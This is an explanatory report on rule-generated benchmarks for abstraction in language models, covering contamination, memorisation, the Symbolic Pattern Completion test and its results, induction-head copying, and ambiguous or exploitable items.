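# Synthetic, rule-generated tests of abstraction in language models

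## What a rule-generated task is and what it is meant to rule out

A rule-generated task is a test whose questions and correct answers come from a computer program. The program applies a stated rule, such as alternation or counting up by a fixed step, to randomly chosen symbols. Researchers give such tests to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it. In one such test question, the model receives the sequence DYDYDYDYDYDY and must give exactly the next three symbols, which are DYD.

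The question comes from Symbolic Pattern Completion, a test of 100 short sequences that Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*. It follows a *template*, a fixed pattern with open slots, in this case "alternate symbols a and b". A program called the *generator* fills the slots. For this question, it drew the symbols D and Y, a visible length of 12 and a continuation length of 3, then wrote out all 15 symbols. The first 12 became the question and the last 3 became the answer key, so nobody had to write an answer by hand. A question together with its correct answer is called an *item*.

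The *surface form* of an item is its particular symbols and wording, as opposed to the rule behind them. DYDYDY and KRKRKR have different surface forms but the same rule. Chakraborty and colleagues use this contrast to describe how models fail. Given DYDYDY, a model that has found the rule writes D next, while a model that depends on surface form may repeat the last symbol, Y, or write the most common symbol in the sequence.

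The rule is also a shorter description of the sequence than the sequence itself. "DY, six times" would hardly get longer if the sequence ran to a thousand symbols, while a thousand random letters usually have no description shorter than the full list. Describing a sequence in a shorter form is called *compression*. The master's thesis *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models* (Álvarez Lucendo, 2026) explains that any model that predicts the next symbol well, including a language model, can serve as a compressor, because a symbol to which the model assigns high probability takes few bits to record. Chakraborty and colleagues present their test as a probe of the capacity for compression.

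### Contamination

Designers use generators largely because of *contamination*, the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Many well-known benchmarks are fixed lists of questions that anyone can download, so the questions are liable to end up in the text that developers collect for later models. *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a multilingual benchmark, notes that researchers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but cannot undo it, and that the risk grows as a benchmark ages. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of whether benchmarks measure what they claim to, considers contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. It adds that the same result can come about more slowly when a whole field works to raise its scores on one benchmark, because the field keeps the methods that happen to suit that benchmark.

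SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, is a recent case. Developers used it widely to compare models after its release in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original human-written fix or details of the problem statement word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identifier. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

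Contamination is an older problem than that and is not limited to programming tests. Deng and colleagues (2024) hid answer options from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GPT-4 reproduced the missing option exactly in 57% of cases. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) recounts this result and names two common responses to contamination, building tests from recent material and generating them with a program. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which itself tests models on newly published text, points out that a recent publication date does not guarantee a clean test set, since contamination ranges from exact copies to overlap in meaning.

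A generator avoids the problem only as long as people keep running it. If they run it once and publish the output, the output is a fixed public test set like any other. One example is ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish, and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles. The Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score for the model and has since corrected the error. The 100 items of Symbolic Pattern Completion are also in a public repository with their answers. The eight models in the main experiment date from 2023 and 2024, too early to have trained on that file, but later models could have done so.

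### What fresh sampling rules out

*Memorisation* means producing an answer because the model stored it, or a near copy of it, from the training data. Fresh sampling works best against storage of the exact text, but even then it gives a weaker guarantee for short, simple templates than for long ones, because there are fewer ways to fill them. Two different capital letters can fill the alternation template in only 26 × 25 = 650 ways, and a large training collection may well contain many of the resulting strings. A template that repeats a block of eight freely chosen letters can be filled in 26<sup>8</sup> ways, about 209 billion, so a random draw is almost certainly new.

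Near copies are harder to exclude. Spiesberger and colleagues define a *semantic duplicate* as a training example that has the same logical structure as a test item but a different surface, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one in Olmo 3's training data for every problem in MBPP, a set of beginner-level programming tasks, and for 76% of the competition programming problems in CodeForces. Developers' standard filters search mainly for shared strings of characters or words, and the most effective one removed only 6.5% of the duplicates. By this definition, KRKRKR is a semantic duplicate of DYDYDY, as is every other string the alternation template generates, because new letters change only the surface.

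Such duplicates seem to help a model more on some tasks than on others. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the stories in MuSR, a set of murder mysteries whose plots follow from an underlying tree of facts. Its accuracy on the other half, which it had not seen in any version, rose from 66% to 86–88%. Accuracy on a different mystery benchmark stayed flat, but the model was close to chance on that one from the start, so this is weak evidence that the gain doesn't transfer. On ZebraLogic, training on rewritten puzzles barely helped, and one way of rewriting them lowered accuracy.

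Fresh sampling cannot rule out that a model learned the rule itself during training, nor is it meant to. This leaves open how much the model worked out during the test. Alternation is common in ordinary text ("hahaha" alternates two letters), so a model may recognise the pattern without having to work out much from the twelve symbols it is given. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Measuring AI Reasoning* with school mathematics. A model that has seen three problems of a certain kind may still have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may only have to complete a familiar pattern. They call this exposure to the kind of task *task contamination*, and distinguish it from contamination with the test items themselves.

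An experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, helps to pull exact text, near copies and rules apart. It had four steps:

1. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web text.
2. They collected the 50-token passages whose second half a model could write out exactly when it saw the first half.
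3. They deleted those passages from the training data.
4. They trained new models from scratch on what remained, and tried the same passages again.

When the researchers deleted only exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a collected passage, the figure fell to about 1%. They searched the original data for a random sample of the passages the models could still complete, and found a near copy of each one. As the filter became stricter, these passages shifted from text such as famous quotations towards patterns that a reader could continue unaided, such as counting in Roman numerals. Most of the apparent completion of unseen text thus depended on near copies, and much of the small remainder followed a rule. Deleting the exact string, which is roughly what fresh sampling achieves,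 was the weakest filter they tried.

### Reciting, reconstructing and recollecting

Rule-governed text had already been a nuisance for researchers who study memorisation. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) examined Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They started from passages of the training data for which a model, given the first 32 tokens, wrote the next 32 exactly. All of these count as memorised by the usual definition, but Prashanth and colleagues thought that the label covered several different things and sorted the passages accordingly.

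A model *recites* a passage that has at least six duplicates in the training data, such as a software licence or a line from the Bible. It *reconstructs* a passage that follows a simple template. It *recollects* the remaining passages, which are neither common nor patterned. To find templates, the researchers wrote a program that looks for only two patterns. Repeating passages repeat one short unit ("Go Go Go"), and incrementing passages contain numbers that form an arithmetic progression ("23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3"). The researchers acknowledge that many other predictable patterns exist.

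Designers of generated tests often use rules such as repetition and fixed increments. Prashanth and colleagues argue that a model that has learned such a pattern can reproduce a passage perfectly even if the passage never appeared in training, so reproducing it is weak evidence of memory. Their data could not demonstrate this, because every passage they examined did appear in training. A year later, Liu and colleagues' retraining experiment with Roman numerals provided more direct evidence.

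Prashanth and colleagues found that the amount of reconstruction barely grew with model size, and they infer that the smallest Pythia models extend repeating and incrementing patterns almost as well as the largest. If a model with 70 million parameters can do this, test designers can't treat a correct continuation of a simple pattern as a sign of unusual ability, whatever it implies about memory.

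Later work supports a separate category for predictable text but not the rest of the scheme. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, reasoned that if the categories reflect different mechanisms, they should leave different traces in a model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. They trained small neural networks to sort passages into categories from those weights alone. The F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) for the worst-recognised category was 64.7% under the 2024 scheme and 89.0% under a simpler scheme of their own. Their scheme separates text the model has not memorised, text it *guesses* because the opening largely determines the continuation, and text it *recalls*. Sorting is easier with fewer categories, but the simpler scheme still clearly outperformed the best four-way scheme after a correction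 for this. A significant share of supposedly memorised passages turned out to be guesses. These results come from Pythia models and may not hold for others.

### The designers' argument

Chakraborty and colleagues write that procedurally generated templates "avoid contamination", and that correct completions "require internalizing the latent rule". Other designers of such tests reason in much the same way. Set out in full, the argument is:

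1. The items are new, so the model did not store the answer.
2. The rule is the only way to the answer.
3. So a correct answer shows *abstraction*: the model found a rule that does not depend on the particular symbols and applied it to new ones.

Drawing new symbols supports only the claim that the model has not stored the answer. A model might still reach the answer without using the rule, and designers have to rule this out through the choice of template, the scoring and the comparison with simpler methods. Whether the conclusion holds is a matter of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures.

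The cases in the rest of the report bear on different parts of this argument. Symbolic Pattern Completion tests whether a model can continue a short sequence that follows one of five rules. Compression tests score a model on how short a description of a sequence it can find. Letter-string analogies (if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?) test whether a model can still apply a familiar rule when the symbols are unfamiliar. Tasks based on counting, formal grammars and puzzles keep the rule and make the items longer. CLadder tests causal reasoning with generated questions. It also raises the problem of answers that a simple classifier can predict without causal reasoning. Experiments with modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face) and with Reasoning Gym, a library of generators, test what a model learns when it trains on a generator's output. ARC, a collection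 of puzzles on coloured grids, tests abstraction with items that people wrote by hand. Several studies compare scores on synthetic tasks with performance on other work.

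## Symbolic pattern completion: five templates and the results

Symbolic Pattern Completion is part of Latent Performance Profiling, Chakraborty and colleagues' method for comparing language models by measurements of their internal activity as well as by their answers. They designed the test to accompany two of those measurements, and they claim that high scores are associated with compact internal representations, not only that some models continue patterns better than others. The rules are simple enough that anyone can check an item by hand, which makes the test a good case for examining what claims a generated task can support.

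### How the generator builds an item

The generator has five rules. *Periodic repetition* repeats a block of symbols, and *alternation* does the same with a block of two. *Mirroring* writes a run of symbols and then the same run backwards. The *bracket* rule closes the most recently opened bracket first. *Modular increments* add a fixed step to each digit and keep only the last digit of the sum, so 9 plus 3 gives 2.

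After choosing a rule, the program samples symbols, writes out the whole sequence and cuts off the end as the answer key, as it did for the DYDYDY question. For modular increments, it samples a starting digit and a step instead of symbols. The model must always add 2, 3 or 4 symbols.

Applying this procedure by hand gives one item for each rule. The digits in the last row come from an example by Chakraborty and colleagues, and the symbols in the other rows are arbitrary.

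| Rule | Sampled values | Visible sequence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic repetition | block PMAW; 10 visible, 3 to add | PMAWPMAWPM | AWP |
| Alternation | H and Q; 9 visible, 2 to add | HQHQHQHQH | QH |
| Mirroring | run TBNSC; 6 visible, 4 to add | TBNSCC | SNBT |
| Brackets | round and square, four deep; 5 visible, 3 to add | `([([]` | `)])` |
| Modular increments | start 7, step 3, modulo 10; 10 visible, 3 to add | 7036925814 | 703 |

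*Modulo 10* means the remainder after division by 10. The visible part ends in 4, so the answer starts with 4 + 3 = 7. Adding 3 to each digit in turn gives 10, 3, 6, 9 and 12, which leave the digits 0, 3, 6, 9 and 2.

The rules make different demands on a solver. The last two symbols are enough to continue an alternation, while a block of four requires tracking the position within it. Mirrors and brackets require recalling earlier symbols in reverse order, and modular increments require a little arithmetic. The number of possible items also differs. Ten starting digits and nine non-zero steps give only 90 modular sequences of any given length, compared with 650 alternations of two capital letters, so sampling new modular items gives especially little protection against memorized strings. The published score averages over the whole file, so it doesn't show which of the five rules a model can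 follow.

Where the sequence is cut off also matters. If the mirrored item above showed only TBNS, a solver could not tell that the sequence reverses, or where. The next section examines faults like this in the actual items.

### Why a pattern test might measure compression

Chakraborty and colleagues link rules to short descriptions, and they hypothesize that when a model finds the rule, its internal activity is also compact, in a sense they can measure. They expect a model with more diffuse activity to be more likely to follow an item's surface form.

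Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every token in a text. If we treat each hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension per number, the hidden states for many tokens form a cloud. The cloud may spread about equally in hundreds of directions, or it may be long in a few directions and almost flat in all the others.

Two formulas express this difference as a number. Both start from the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how strongly each pair of dimensions varies together. Its eigenvalues, λ<sub>1</sub>, λ<sub>2</sub> and so on, give the variance of the cloud along a set of perpendicular directions. The *participation ratio* is

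PR = (Σ λ<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / Σ λ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>

The *effective rank* uses each direction's share of the total variance, p<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub> / Σ λ<sub>j</sub>, and is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

ER = exp(−Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>)

(Chakraborty and colleagues write the effective rank with singular values, which for a covariance matrix are the same numbers as the eigenvalues.)

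Each formula estimates how many directions the cloud effectively varies along. Both give 4 if four directions share the variance equally, and 1 if one direction has all of it. Between these extremes, the results differ. With shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the participation ratio is about 1.9 and the effective rank about 2.6, because squaring gives the largest direction more influence over the participation ratio. The researchers then divide each result by the number of eigenvalues, so that the maximum is 1.

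They took these measurements while the models read 100 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, not the pattern sequences. For each model, they recorded the highest value from the last layer. A low value therefore means the model's final hidden states stay in relatively few directions when it reads everyday English.

Having compact hidden states is different from finding a short description of a sequence, and neither mathematically implies the other. A model could apply "step 3, modulo 10" correctly with activity spread over hundreds of directions, and another could represent every text in a few directions by discarding information it needs. Unlike the compression tests in a later section, the task neither requires a description of the sequence nor measures the length of one. The argument that Symbolic Pattern Completion tests compression therefore depends on whether models with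 compact hidden states actually score higher.

### The results for eight models

Chakraborty and colleagues tested eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters: five from the Qwen family, two from the LLaMA family, and Mistral-7B. Each question followed ten solved examples drawn at random from the task file. A formula that compares characters scored the model's continuation from 0 to 1. This formula is lenient, as the next section explains.

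The solved examples make the task a weaker test of abstraction because they can show the model the rule it needs. If the five rules are equally common in the file, ten random examples include at least one with the same rule as the question about 89% of the time. The model then has to recognise which demonstrated rule applies, which is less demanding than finding an unfamiliar one. Scores generally rose as the researchers increased the number of examples from zero to ten.

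Models with more compact hidden states did score higher. The correlation between score and participation ratio was −0.79, and between score and effective rank −0.71. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 that there is no linear relationship.) These are large values, but eight models are few. A standard way to work out the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which puts the correlation on a scale where its error is roughly normal:

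1. The transformed value of −0.79 is ½ ln(0.21 / 1.79), or about −1.07.
2. Its standard error is 1 / √(8 − 3), or about 0.45.
3. The 95% interval on this scale runs from about −1.95 to −0.19.
4. Transformed back into correlations, it runs from about −0.96 to −0.19.

The data are therefore compatible with anything from a weak relationship to an almost perfect one. For effective rank, the same calculation gives an interval of about −0.94 to −0.01, which barely excludes zero. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the eight models as independent. Five of them are Qwen models, and models from one family share much of their design and training data.

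### Model size

The association between higher scores and more compact hidden states remained after Chakraborty and colleagues controlled for model size. Size could have produced the association if larger models both scored higher and had more compact hidden states. The researchers ranked the models on each quantity, removed the part of the ranking that the number of parameters could predict, and correlated what was left. The correlation was −0.90 for the participation ratio and −0.82 for effective rank. This is the best evidence in the study that the pattern scores track something other than size.

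The reported p-values, 0.003 and 0.013, seem not to account for size as an extra variable, since they match a test on eight models with no control for it. A test that accounts for it gives about 0.006 and 0.024, which doesn't change the conclusion. A more serious limit is that controlling for size doesn't account for other differences between model families, such as training data, and eight models are too few to control for much else.

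Scores did not rise steadily with model size. Qwen-7B scored 0.842, and Qwen-32B, which was outside the main group of eight, scored 0.844. On a 100-item test, that gap of 0.002 equals a fifth of one item, while the sampling error of a score near 0.84 can be as large as 0.07 in either direction, so the two models are indistinguishable on this test. Having more than four times as many parameters may bring no benefit on such short patterns. Faulty items could also keep both models at the same level, however capable they are.

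Chakraborty and colleagues tested none of the frontier models of 2026. They used one recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, but only to grade answers to other tasks. It is unknown whether current models still make mistakes on these five rules, and whether compactness would still predict which models make them.

### How firm the two measures are

A correlation between scores and compactness is only informative if compactness is measured reliably, and some of the researchers' checks on this are reassuring. When they repeated the measurements on two other collections of text, the order of the models changed little for effective rank (the rank correlations between collections were 0.88 to 1.00) and somewhat more for the participation ratio (0.67 to 0.86). LLaMA-3B had the highest effective rank and Qwen-14B the lowest on all three collections.

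In language models, a few dimensions of the hidden state are known to vary far more than the rest, and they could dominate both formulas. On average, the largest dimension accounted for about 9% of the variance. When the researchers capped the extreme values in the five largest dimensions, the order of the models did not change. This analysis used a smaller sample of hidden states. Without any control for size, the rank correlation with the pattern scores was −0.76 for effective rank and −0.69 for the participation ratio (p = 0.058 for the latter, just above the usual threshold of 0.05).

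The choice of layer and summary is harder to defend. In the middle layers of all eight models, nearly all the variance lay along a single direction, so measurements taken there would differ little between models. When Chakraborty and colleagues summarised each model by its lowest value instead of its highest, the ranking by effective rank reversed, which would turn the negative correlation with pattern scores into a positive one. The median and the mean gave broadly the same order as the highest value, which supports the original choice. Still, the finding concerns one way of measuring compactness, and the researchers ask anyone who uses these measures to report how they summarised them.

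The design is also somewhat circular, because the researchers derived the task from trends they had seen in the internal measurements and then tested it on the same eight models. They contrast the result with three standard benchmarks of knowledge, multi-step reasoning and instruction-following, whose correlations with the internal measurements they describe as weak or insignificant. But those correlations ranged from −0.32 to −0.75, and the strongest is about the same size as the uncontrolled rank correlations for the pattern task, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds.

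### A check on a task that others wrote

Chakraborty and colleagues addressed part of this problem by using a symbolic task they had not designed, the Dyck language task from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that were difficult for earlier models. A *Dyck language* is the set of all correctly balanced strings of brackets. The model sees the beginning of such a string and must write the brackets that close it. This task is similar to the bracket rule in their own generator.

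Models with a lower effective rank tended to do better, as the hypothesis predicts. The rank correlation across the eight models was −0.69 (p = 0.058), and it weakened to −0.55 (p = 0.16) after the researchers controlled for size. They conclude that they cannot separate this result from a general effect of scale.

The check is too small to refute the hypothesis, since a true correlation of −0.55 would usually fail to reach significance with eight models. But after controlling for model size, the association is clear only on the task built to show it, not on the outside task. A larger group of models, ideally including several families at each size, would test the hypothesis better than further analysis of these eight.

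### Putting a number on the complexity of a rule

The difficulty of Symbolic Pattern Completion can be adjusted only by changing the sequence length or choosing among five rules. *SYMSeqBench* (Zajzon, Bouhadjar and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that can generate rules of a chosen complexity. These rules are *grammars*, which specify which symbols may follow which. One can draw such a grammar as a network of states connected by arrows, and any path along the arrows produces a valid string.

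The package measures complexity by *topological entropy*, the rate at which the number of different valid strings grows with their length. To calculate it, one writes the grammar as a table with a 1 wherever one state may follow another and a 0 elsewhere, finds the largest eigenvalue of that table, and takes its natural logarithm. Three small grammars with the symbols a and b illustrate the scale:

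- If a and b must alternate, there are two valid strings of every length, one starting with each symbol. The number never grows, the largest eigenvalue is 1, and the entropy is 0.
- If anything may follow anything except that b may not follow b, there are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 strings of lengths one to five. The eigenvalue is about 1.62 and the entropy about 0.48.
- If every order is allowed, the number of strings doubles with each symbol, and the entropy is about 0.69.

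To produce a grammar with a chosen entropy, the program starts from a random network and changes one arrow at a time until the network's entropy is close to the target. Users can also set other properties, such as the number of symbols and the density of the arrows.

Alternation, periodic repetition and modular increments all have zero topological entropy once the generator has sampled their symbols, because only one symbol can come next at any point. These rules may still differ in difficulty for a model, which topological entropy does not capture. The measure also applies only to grammars with a finite number of states. Mirrors and brackets of unlimited depth need a more powerful type of grammar, because a solver must remember an ever longer series of open symbols. Zajzon and colleagues add that topological entropy requires full knowledge of the grammar and ignores how often the grammar's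 paths occur in practice, so two grammars with the same value can produce very different collections of strings.

For grammars within its scope, the measure does seem to rise with difficulty. Zajzon and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network from scratch on sequences with a recording of a spoken word for each symbol. Because the same word could belong to several states of the grammar, the network had to use the preceding words to name the right state. Accuracy was 87% to 93% at an entropy of 1.71, where each further symbol multiplies the number of valid strings by about 5.5, and 45% to 61% at an entropy of 2.61, where the factor is about 13.6.

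The two conditions used different networks, which weakens the comparison. However, a lack of parameters is unlikely to explain the drop, because the networks on the harder grammar had 52 to 62 million parameters, against 1.6 to 4.3 million on the easier one. Two levels of entropy are too few to establish how accuracy changes between them. These networks also learned one grammar from 200,000 training sequences, whereas a language model in Symbolic Pattern Completion must identify the rule from a prompt.

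Psychologists who teach people artificial grammars have long worried that their subjects answer correctly by recognising familiar fragments instead of learning the rule. The package can also calculate how often a test string's fragments occurred in the training strings, and can select valid test strings that bear little resemblance to the training set. Symbolic Pattern Completion samples new symbols but has no comparable control over how closely a question resembles the solved examples before it.

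### Completing patterns with very small networks

*CogScale* (Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut, 2026) takes a simpler approach to difficulty, giving each task settings for properties such as sequence length and number of symbols. Its 14 generated tasks are meant to test new network designs with little compute before anyone trains them on a large body of text. The task closest to periodic repetition shows a repeating motif with some symbols masked, and the network must fill them in. The motif has 4 symbols at the easier level and 10 at the harder level.

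The program can create new sequences throughout training, and Bendi-Ouis and colleagues argue that this forces a network to learn the rules instead of memorising. It does prevent the network from relying on memorised individual sequences. But because the training and test sequences come from the same generator, the network may not have learned a rule it could apply outside the task.

The researchers trained seven designs with about 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 parameters, far fewer than the billions in a language model. With 10,000 parameters, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, filled the gaps in the harder patterns with an average error rate of 8%. An *echo state network* of the same size did almost as well, at 10%. Most of its connections are random and never change, and training adjusts only the final layer, which produces the answer.

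A largely random network comes so close that filling in a periodic pattern seems to take little more than a memory of earlier symbols. If every sequence at a given level has a motif of the same length, a network can often fill a gap by recalling the symbol one motif length earlier. But on the harder version of the sorting task, which requires putting symbols into a specified order, the best echo state network had an error rate of 71%, while the best transformers made no errors.

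These results fit Prashanth and colleagues' earlier finding that even the smallest Pythia models extend repeating text almost as well as the largest. They do not show that Symbolic Pattern Completion is equally easy for a language model, because the small networks were trained on the task itself, whereas a language model gets only ten examples.

CogScale also shows how hard it is to vary difficulty without changing anything else. One type of transformer, with 100,000 parameters, averaged 41% error on motifs of 4 symbols and 0% on motifs of 10. Bendi-Ouis and colleagues supplied more training sequences for the longer motifs, which may well explain why the model did better on them even though they look harder.

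## What a correct continuation shows: copying, ambiguity and scoring

A correct continuation is evidence of abstraction only if simpler methods would have got it wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues publish the five rules of Symbolic Pattern Completion, an example string for each and the scoring formula. These details are enough to calculate how well some simpler methods would score. The calculations about their task in this section are not from their paper.

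### A program that only looks for repeats

A sequence has *period* p if every symbol equals the one p places before it. A program of a few lines can use this to continue a sequence:

1. Try p = 1, then 2, then 3, and so on.
2. Stop at the first p for which every visible symbol matches the one p places earlier.
3. Copy each new symbol from p places back.

If nothing repeats, p reaches the length of the visible sequence and the program simply starts again from the first symbol. It contains no rule for mirrors, brackets or arithmetic. On the five items from the previous section, it gives these answers:

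| Rule | Visible sequence | Period used | Program's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic repetition | PMAWPMAWPM | 4 | AWP | AWP |
| Alternation | HQHQHQHQH | 2 | QH | QH |
| Mirroring | TBNSCC | 6 (no repeat) | TBNS | SNBT |
| Brackets | `([([]` | 5 (no repeat) | `([(` | `)])` |
| Modular increments | 7036925814 | 10 (no repeat) | 703 | 703 |

The program gets the digits right because repeatedly adding a fixed step modulo 10 always leads back to the starting digit. This takes ten additions for steps of 1, 3, 7 or 9, five for steps of 2, 4, 6 or 8, and two for a step of 5. The string 7036925814 is exactly one cycle, so copying its first three digits gives the answer without any adding. Chakraborty and colleagues' sequences have 8 to 24 symbols, so most digit items probably show at least one full cycle.

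The program fails on the mirrored item in the table because that item folds back only once. However, the published example of mirroring, TOOTTOOT, has period 4, and the program correctly continues it with TOO. If the other mirrored items repeat in the same way, the program can solve four of the five rules once a full cycle is visible. (One cycle is enough if all its symbols differ, and two are always enough.) The file has 17 to 23 items per rule, so the program would get 77 to 83 out of 100 by solving everything except the brackets. Qwen-7B, the best of the eight models in the main experiment, averaged 0.842 under more lenient scoring. It may have worked out the rules, but its score doesn't distinguish it from a program that did not.

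### Induction heads

Language models have a well-studied mechanism for this kind of copying. It relies on *attention heads*, components that draw information from earlier tokens into the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes *induction heads*, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the probability of whatever came next.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the mechanism needs two layers. Suppose each letter of PMAWPMAWPM is one token. A head in the first layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so both As carry the information "preceded by M". At the final M, a head in the second layer attends to the tokens with that record, which are the As, and makes A more likely as the next symbol. TOOTTOOT requires a match on two symbols, because both O and T have followed T, but only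 T has followed OT. In 7036925814, the head has no match because 4 has not occurred before. One more visible digit would let it copy the rest of the cycle.

Periodic repetition, which some studies use to test abstraction, closely resembles the sequences researchers use to study copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), which introduces models with a separate copying component, tests them on a series of random tokens followed by the same series again. Copying alone predicts the whole second half. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads on sequences of 128 tokens, and they copied less accurately as the distance between the repeats grew.

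Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested how much pattern recognition depends on induction heads. After seeing ten labelled examples, Llama-3-8B had to classify a new four-letter string as either a repeated pair, as in XHXH, or random. Its accuracy was 91.3%. The researchers then disabled the 1% of heads that best matched earlier tokens by replacing their output with an average value. Accuracy fell to 59.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers reduced it only to 85.9%. For strings such as XBVBX, which read the same in both directions, disabling the matching heads reduced accuracy from 80.4% to 53.0%.

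These were classification questions, so the heads may have been retrieving labels from similar examples instead of continuing a sequence. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the matching is approximate and not limited to identical tokens. Copying can also involve some abstraction, since an induction head works for symbols that the model has never seen together. But the head applies the same procedure, "continue as before", to every item, so a model that relies on it does not have to discover which rule the generator used.

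### Making copying fail

For modular increments, the designers can stop the sequence before it completes a cycle. Given 7036, the period program outputs 703, while the correct continuation under the rule is 925. A similar cut works for mirrors if the prompt includes the fold but not a whole mirrored unit. It doesn't work for alternation or periodic repetition, where copying is the correct solution because nobody can predict a block of random symbols before it starts to repeat.

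A different design can separate repetition from literal copying. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) used two rules, ABA and ABB. Each question gave two complete examples and the first two tokens of a third, with no tokens shared between examples. In letters, an ABA question might be KRK, TMT, WF, with W as the answer. An ordinary induction head has no earlier F to look up, so the model must carry over the relation between positions. Llama-3-70B answered 95% of the questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from choosing randomly between the third example's two tokens.

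Yang and colleagues also looked for the mechanism by transferring internal activity from an ABA question to an ABB question and checking whether the answer changed to match. They identified early attention heads that represent a token's role (A or B) instead of its identity, middle heads that predict the next role, and late heads that retrieve the token filling that role. The middle heads were distinct from ordinary induction heads. This is good evidence that at least one language model can do more than copy, and the task was nearly as simple as Symbolic Pattern Completion.

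### Too few digits

The 90 possible modular sequences of a given length are all sections of just 17 repeating loops of digits: four loops of ten digits, eight of five and five of two. Some of these loops, such as 0123456789 and 02468, are very common in ordinary text. Any two neighbouring digits determine the next one (7 then 0 gives 3), so a table with 90 entries is enough to answer every modular item, whatever its length.

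Using more symbols would help. If the generator counted modulo 997 and separated the numbers with spaces, there would be 997 × 996 = 993,012 combinations of starting number and non-zero step. Because 997 is prime, no sequence would repeat before its 998th number. The prompt would have to state the modulus, because the model could not otherwise infer where the numbers wrap around.

An experiment with small networks supports this repair. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB questions, varying the number of symbols in the training data. To test whether a network represented the rule separately from the symbols, they measured its average internal activity for each rule and swapped one average for the other during a question. If the network uses such a representation, its answer should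 flip to the one the other rule gives. The answer never flipped in networks trained with 50 symbols, flipped in 5% of cases with 100, and flipped nearly always with 500 or more. Yet the networks trained with 100 symbols answered new questions correctly.

Li and Webb also trained networks on data in which each symbol appeared only in role A or only in role B, then reversed the roles for the test. Networks trained on 100 symbols failed, while those trained on a larger vocabulary still answered correctly. Much longer training produced abstraction even with small vocabularies. The researchers varied the training data, not the test, and language models train on far more varied text than these networks. Still, the results confirm that a network can give correct answers over a small set of symbols without an abstract representation of the rule.

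### When several rules fit

The string TOOTTOOT fits both mirroring and periodic repetition. Both rules give the same next symbols, so the scoring is fair, but we can't tell from a correct answer which rule the model followed.

The published bracket example, `()()(){}`, is a more serious problem. If this is the prompt, every bracket is already closed, so the rule of closing the most recent open bracket does not determine the next symbol. Repeating the whole string would give `()`, adding curly pairs to match the three round ones would give `{}`, and moving on to a third type would give `[]`. If the last two symbols are the answer, the prompt is `()()()` and the model must predict `{}`, although another `()` is the obvious continuation. In either case, an answer key with a single entry marks reasonable answers as wrong.

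A generator can find many such items automatically by applying every rule in its library to the visible part. If two rules fit but give different answers, it can discard the item. Where several continuations are valid, it can accept any of them. To learn which rule a model follows, designers also need items on which the rules give different answers but the solved examples show which one applies. TBNSCC would be such an item if the examples before it all showed mirrors.

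Any finite sequence fits infinitely many rules, so a solver has to prefer the simplest, as the compression tests in the next section require. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) removes this uncertainty by limiting the possible rules and supplying enough examples to determine the right one. A model is given pairs of strings, before and after a hidden transformation, and must write down the shortest set of rules that explains them. In one example, b becomes a whenever it follows ba.

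The guarantee comes from a mathematical result about rules that look at no more than k neighbouring symbols. If such a rule depends only on the input, a known algorithm can recover it from all the strings of up to k symbols and their outputs. Hua and colleagues call this set the *characteristic sample*. For the example above, k is 3 and the sample has 15 strings, counting the empty one. The transformation changes bab to baa and leaves the other 14 as they are.

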